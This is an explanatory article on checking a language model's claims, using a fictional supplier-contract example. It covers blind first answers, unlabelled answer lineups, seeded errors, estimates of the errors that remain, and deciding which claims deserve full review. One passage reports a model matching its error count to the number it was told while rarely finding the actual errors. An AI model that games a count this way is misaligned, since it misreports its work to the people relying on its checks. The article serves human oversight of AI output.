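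However, as in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people with the AI's help scored lower than the AI alone. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, against 87% for the AI. Veterinary radiologists who saw the flags early scored 91%, against 94% for the AI, and fact-checkers who read explanations scored 74%, against 78%. An organization that employs a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore choose the display that reduces the reviewer's accuracy least when the AI is wrong, even if the reviewer scores a few points lower when the AI is right.

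## Setting up a check of a language model's claims

Suppose a company asks a language model how much notice it must give to end each of its supplier contracts. For one contract, the model answers that the notice period is 60 days under clause 14.2. That clause does give 60 days, but clause 22, several pages later, raises the period to 90 days once the contract has renewed, as this one has. (The contract and its figures are fictional.)

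A reviewer who sees the model's claim first will probably turn to clause 14.2, find the 60 days and approve. To avoid this, a case manager gives the reviewer only the contract and asks how much notice the company must give to end it today. The reviewer writes down a period, the clauses it depends on and how sure they are, and only then sees the model's claim. If the two answers differ, the reviewer rereads the clauses and gives a reason for keeping or changing their own. Their original answer stays on file either way.

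In another version, the reviewer gets the contract with several possible answers and does not know which one is the model's:

- 30 days under clause 9.1
- 45 days under clause 17.3
- 60 days under clause 14.2
- 90 days under clause 22
- None of these (write in your own answer)

The case manager took the other periods from elsewhere in the contract. The contract allows 30 days for paying invoices and 45 days for replacing faulty goods, so a reviewer who picks either period has not read it carefully. This version suits a second reviewer, who cannot tell from it what the model or the first reviewer concluded.

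The last option matters because people tend to stay within a list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 450 people classified pictures, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. Some saw a shortlist of a model's most likely answers, without ranks or scores. The shortlists mostly improved accuracy, especially when their length varied with the model's uncertainty. People were free to answer something else, but they chose from the shortlist 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task and the type of list. That was sensible, since the shortlists nearly always contained the right answer. In a search for errors, the list may well omit the right answer, and people who stay within it would then choose a wrong one.

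For a whole batch of claims, the procedure looks like this:

1. The case manager sorts the claims by type and by how much damage a mistake could do.
2. The case manager mixes in claims with known errors and keeps a private list of them.
3. The reviewer sees the question and the source, and records an answer or "can't tell".
4. The software reveals the model's claim. The reviewer accepts it, rejects it or marks it as partly right, and gives a reason.
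5. For the most important claims, a second reviewer repeats the check without knowing the result of the first.
6. The case manager removes the seeded errors, counts how many the reviewers caught, and estimates how many real errors are left.

Reviewers should give a reason even when they agree with the model, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. For a claim about a contract, for example, the reviewer would name the relevant clause, which is hard to do without opening the contract. The same work recommends auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the model, because a careless reviewer would go unnoticed there.

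*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports the closest published test of such a procedure. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points off on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

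Raters objected to 44% of the planted scores and to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. However, they seldom changed their own ratings, and only 17% of the changes they made after seeing a planted score moved towards it. Recording their own answers first may have protected them even when they didn't notice that the AI was wrong. Nobody in the study saw the AI's scores before rating, so it can't show how much rating first helped.

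### What the case manager can hide

How much of the procedure is possible depends on the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Example | What the reviewer does before seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among options | Which of five categories a complaint belongs to | Chooses a category |
| Fact with a source | The notice period in a contract | Finds the answer in the source |
| Extended argument, program or recommendation | Advice to replace a supplier | Lists what a good answer must cover, or writes tests that the program must pass |

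A choice among options is the easiest to check blind, because the alternatives already exist. Statisticians use a similar test, also called the lineup protocol, to check whether a statistical model fits its data. As *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains, software hides a plot of the real data among plots simulated as if the model were correct, and an observer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. With *m* plots, the chance of picking the real one by luck is 1/*m*, or 5% with 20 plots, so picking it is evidence that the model is wrong. The method works well because a computer can produce as many suitable alternatives as the test needs.

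Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use unlabelled alternatives too. They often want to know whether an internal feature of a network responds to something recognizable, such as mentions of food. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the evaluator sees four short texts that activate a feature and one "intruder" that does not, and has to find the intruder. Nobody proposes an explanation of the feature, so the evaluator has nothing to agree with. (The evaluator in that work was itself a language model.)

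For a fact with a source, the case manager should hide the citation as well as the answer. If the model cited only clause 14.2 and the reviewer receives only that clause, the reviewer will miss anything relevant in clause 22. The reviewer can read all of a ten-page contract, but for a 300-page one, the case manager could search for words like "notice", "terminate" and "renewal" and pass on every section that contains them.

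The case manager can hide much less from a reviewer when the model's output is an extended argument. A reviewer cannot write their own forty-page report on suppliers before reading the model's, but they can write down what would change their mind, such as a supplier's price or record of late deliveries, and then check whether the report deals with it. The case manager can also withhold the model's stated confidence and other readers' opinions.

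Long answers need this care because small error rates add up. If a report relies on 30 facts and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

### Where the lineup analogy breaks down

The procedure includes the answer "partly right" because a claim can be, unlike a suspect in a police lineup, who either committed the crime or did not. For example, sixty days was the correct period until the contract renewed, so a reviewer limited to "right" or "wrong" would lose information with either answer. The question also needs to specify a date, because the correct answer can change over time.

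Plausible wrong answers are also hard to write. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes examiners' rule of thumb that a wrong option on a multiple-choice test should attract about 5% of test takers unless the question is very easy. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 47% of the wrong options written by AI and 35% of those written by people fell short of this. A lineup full of options that few people choose has a small effective size and gives little protection. Each contract claim has only one or two reviewers, so the case manager can't measure how tempting a single option was. They can, however, pool many claims to measure how tempting a kind of option is, such as periods taken from elsewhere in the contract.

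An alternative to a model's claim may turn out to be true, whereas a police force can usually make sure that its fillers are innocent. In the contract example, the case manager might include 90 days simply because the figure appears in clause 22, and then count a reviewer who picks it as careless. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 planted errors as invalid. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used intruder tests on a model of protein structure, the supposed intruder activated the feature in 5.8% of trials overall, but in 22 of 24 trials for one feature.

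Asking an expert to approve the alternatives helps, but experts can disagree about what is valid. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts reviewed 150 multiple-choice questions that a model had generated from British public health guidance. They agreed on whether a question was valid 81% of the time, only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). According to *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, a "wrong" option may be defensible if the strongest candidates are the ones who prefer it. A case manager should likewise reread the source whenever a usually reliable reviewer picks a filler.

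Wording can also reveal which answer came from the model. Similarly, the right answer on an exam is often the longest because its author has qualified it carefully. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, always picking the longest option on Spanish medical entrance exams gave the right answer 34.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. *OmniReasoner* (2026) describes a remedy for questions about videos. One model writes four options of nearly equal length and detail, and a second model tries to answer without seeing the video. The researchers discard any question that the second model can answer confidently.

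For contracts, the case manager can reduce every option to a number of days and a clause. A colleague who has not seen the contract can then try to guess which option is the model's. If there are four options and the colleague guesses correctly much more than a quarter of the time, something is revealing the model's answer.

### When the reviewer cannot answer unaided

A blind first answer is useless if the reviewer does not know enough to give one. One of the videos in Dong and colleagues' study wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, a stage of cell division that comes after the copying is done. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI detected the mistake. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim should answer "can't tell" and then use the model's claim as a guide to what to look up.

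It often helps to split the claim into parts that a less expert reviewer can check. The notice claim has at least four:

- Clause 14.2 applies when the customer ends the contract.
- The period in that clause is 60 days.
- The period starts when the supplier receives the notice.
- No other clause changes the period.

Someone without legal training could check the second part in seconds. The mistake is in the last part, and checking that requires reading the whole contract. Splitting a claim therefore shows where an expert's time should go, but does not always remove the need for an expert. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to summaries of witness testimony, and helps reviewers look for missing facts as well as unsupported ones. A reviewer who only checks the statements in a summary will not notice what the model left out. An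 argument can also fail even when all its facts are correct, so somebody still has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

Programs are easier to check because the reviewer can run them. Suppose a model writes a program that calculates the last day for giving notice. Before seeing its output, the reviewer works out a few answers by hand. For a contract that ends on December 31 with 60 days' notice, the answer is November 1. The reviewer should also include awkward cases, such as a leap year or a contract that has renewed. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both, such as counting only working days.

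Planted errors can show how well the tests catch mistakes. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a page of course material, gives a short division program and three copies, each with one small change, such as starting a counter at 1 instead of 0. A good set of tests should fail all three copies. If a copy passes, the tests could miss a similar mistake by the model.

For mathematics and some software, a model can write a proof that a computer checks step by step. The reviewer then doesn't need to follow the proof, but must make sure that the model has proved the right statement. If the statement requires only that a sorting program always return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. As in other checks, reviewers can write down what the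 statement should require before they see the model's version. Most recommendations can't be proved this way, though a calculation within one sometimes can.

### Estimating how many errors are left

Software engineers have used planted errors to check programs for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces the method to work by Mills in 1972, in which one team member planted errors in a program and another looked for them. The share of planted errors the second person found gave an estimate of how many real ones remained.

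Suppose the company has 1,000 claims about its contracts, and the case manager mixes in 60 more with known errors. The reviewers catch 45 of these 60, or 75%. They also find 37 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

real errors in the batch = 37 / 0.75 ≈ 49

real errors left = 49 − 37 = 12

A 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 63% to 84%:

| True catch rate | Real errors in the batch | Real errors left |
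|---|---|---|
| 63% | 59 | 22 |
| 75% | 49 | 12 |
| 84% | 44 | 7 |

So the estimate is 12, with a range of roughly 7 to 22. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores the role of luck in which real errors the reviewers caught. Allowing for that widens it to very roughly 4 to 26. The company can be fairly confident that the batch still contains errors, but should not rely on the exact number.

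The 37 must also be real errors. If 10 of them were false alarms, the reviewers found only 27, and the estimate of what remains falls to 9. Someone therefore has to confirm each rejection. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran separate tests for missed errors and false alarms on an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure how many the system would find, and checked 316 of its objections to 60 other papers to see how many were justified.

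There is also a way to estimate the remaining errors without planting any. Cook describes the Lincoln index, which needs two people to search the same material independently. If one finds 15 errors, the other finds 20, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is

15 × 20 / 3 = 100

The errors should be equally hard to find, though the two people can differ in skill. If some errors are obvious to everyone, the two lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. A company that already has two blind reviewers can get this estimate with almost no extra work and compare it with the one from seeded errors.

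### Making seeded errors realistic

The estimate of 12 assumes that real and seeded errors are equally hard to catch. This is doubtful because, according to the 2010 spreadsheet paper, people tend to seed simple errors, and software teams have estimated the number of easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the AI systems found nearly everything, so Litvak made the errors harder by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. In a batch of contract claims, the equivalent is an answer that leaves out an exception, so the case manager should plant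 some of those as well as wrong numbers.

A company that measures its catch rate with planted errors would greatly overestimate it by leaving out the errors that hardly anyone finds. *Is That Clear?* (2026) planted mistakes in a language model's replies to everyday questions. So few people in the pilot noticed the factual errors that the main study used only replies that broke one of the user's stated requirements. That was reasonable for an experiment comparing two designs, because it needed people to catch some of the errors.

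Cook suggests making a separate estimate for each kind of error. Suppose half of the 60 seeded errors were wrong numbers and half were missing exceptions, and that most of the real errors were missing exceptions:

| Kind of error | Seeded errors caught | Real errors caught | Real errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 27 of 30 (90%) | 9 | 1 |
| Missing exception | 18 of 30 (60%) | 28 | about 19 |
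| Both | 45 of 60 (75%) | 37 | about 20 |

The reviewers' catch totals are the same as before, but the estimate rises from 12 to 20. However, each catch rate now rests on only 30 seeded errors. As Litvak points out, the method also fails for any kind of error that reviewers never catch, because finding none could mean there are none or many.

Errors of the same kind can differ in how hard they are to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports an experiment on 17 programs that did the same job. The researchers made 408 copies with one planted error each and measured how long each copy ran before it failed. The planted errors varied widely in how hard they were to find, and so did the programs' original errors. This is mildly encouraging, since a varied set of planted errors can at least cover the same range of difficulty. As in a face search,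 past mistakes also make good test cases, and the case manager can recreate them in other contracts.

Adding 60 errors also raises the batch's error rate from about 5% to about 10%, which may make reviewers more suspicious than usual. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) limited this problem by spreading 12 planted errors over three copies of each paper, with a clean fourth copy to measure false alarms. A company with a steady flow of claims could spread its planted errors over several months.

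Reviewers, including any language models that help with the checking, should not know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 the number of errors in a text raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99, because it matched its count to the number it was given. Its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

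### Removing the seeded errors

Seeded errors that nobody catches stay in the batch until someone removes them. In a worked example from Simon Fraser University, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 of an estimated 300 original ones, which leaves 27 seeded faults and 81 original ones in the program. In the contract batch, 15 uncaught seeded errors would remain alongside about 12 real ones, so the company would have added more than half of the remaining errors itself.

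QATestLab's *What Is Software Bug Seeding?*, a post by a testing company, warns that testers often forget to remove them. It advises planting errors only in a separate copy of the program and checking twice before release. For the contracts, the case manager can do the following:

- Keep the original 1,000 claims in a file that nobody edits, and mix the seeded errors only into the reviewers' copy.
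- Build the final version from the original file, adding the reviewers' confirmed corrections.
- Have a second person check the final version against the private list of 60.
- Make sure that nobody acts on any claim before this is done.
- Tell the reviewers afterwards which claims were false, in case they remember one.

The safest way to make the seeded errors is from extra contracts whose terms the company has already confirmed. If the case manager alters one of the 1,000 claims instead, the reviewer never sees the original claim, so it still has to be checked.

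### Which claims deserve the full procedure

The full procedure is slow because the reviewer has to answer the question without the model's help. If that takes 12 minutes per contract, checking all 1,000 claims takes 200 hours, about as long as doing the work without a model. The company gets a second, independent reading but saves no time. A quick check, in which the reviewer sees the claim and looks up the cited clause, might take 3 minutes per contract, or 50 hours in total.

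Even ordinary checking can use up the hours that an AI tool saved, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes. In simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted medical note. That time can be worthwhile, since the same review reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

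Whether the full procedure is worth the extra time depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong and how much harm an uncaught error would do. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong and *H* the cost of missing the error. The full procedure is worth it if

*p* × (catch rate of full procedure − catch rate of quick check) × *H* > extra cost of full procedure

Suppose the quick check catches 75% of errors and the full procedure 90%. The extra nine minutes cost $12 at $80 an hour. If 5% of claims are wrong, the full procedure pays for itself when a missed error would cost more than

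12 / (0.05 × 0.15) = $1,600

Being tied to an expensive supplier for another year could easily cost that much, while a mistake about a $200 subscription would not. If there is reason to think a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, the threshold falls to $400.

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, derive a related rule for a reviewer with a limited budget. The reviewer should check a response when

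η > α + β*c*

Here η is the chance that the reviewer would change the response and *c* is the cost of checking it. The constant α depends on how many needless checks the organization will tolerate, and β on how tight its budget is. Because a long contract costs more to check than a short one, it needs a higher chance of error to justify a check. The rule counts every correction as equally valuable, so the company would still have to prioritize claims with serious consequences.

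The chance of error is the hardest part to estimate. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested several ways to estimate it for translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. The best was to have a panel of models stronger than the translators score each translation for risk. The riskiest 10% contained 81.6% of the major errors. Models about as strong as the translators were clearly worse. Other models had identified the major errors with the help of a human translation, but the panel's risk scores were also the best signal when Metzger compared them with 500 judgements of his own.

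If a score worked equally well on contracts, the riskiest 100 claims would contain about 40 of the 49 real errors. The full procedure would catch about 36 of them in 20 hours, while reviewers who quickly checked all 1,000 claims found 37 in 50 hours. Nobody knows whether contract errors are as predictable as translation errors, so the company would have to test this on its own claims first.

Figures for how much human checking an organization could have skipped can be misleading when they are calculated after the checking is done. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of a model's checks on application forms needed no human intervention, because they were either correct or obviously wrong. But the researchers learned which ones were correct by evaluating them. An organization that wants to skip claims has to predict which ones are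 correct without checking them.

It also gets no feedback on the claims it skips. If the risk score wrongly rates some claims as low-risk, such as those about contracts with amendments in a separate file, no one will ever find the errors in them. The case manager should therefore send a random sample of low-risk claims through the full procedure, mixed in with the risky ones so that reviewers can't tell which are which.
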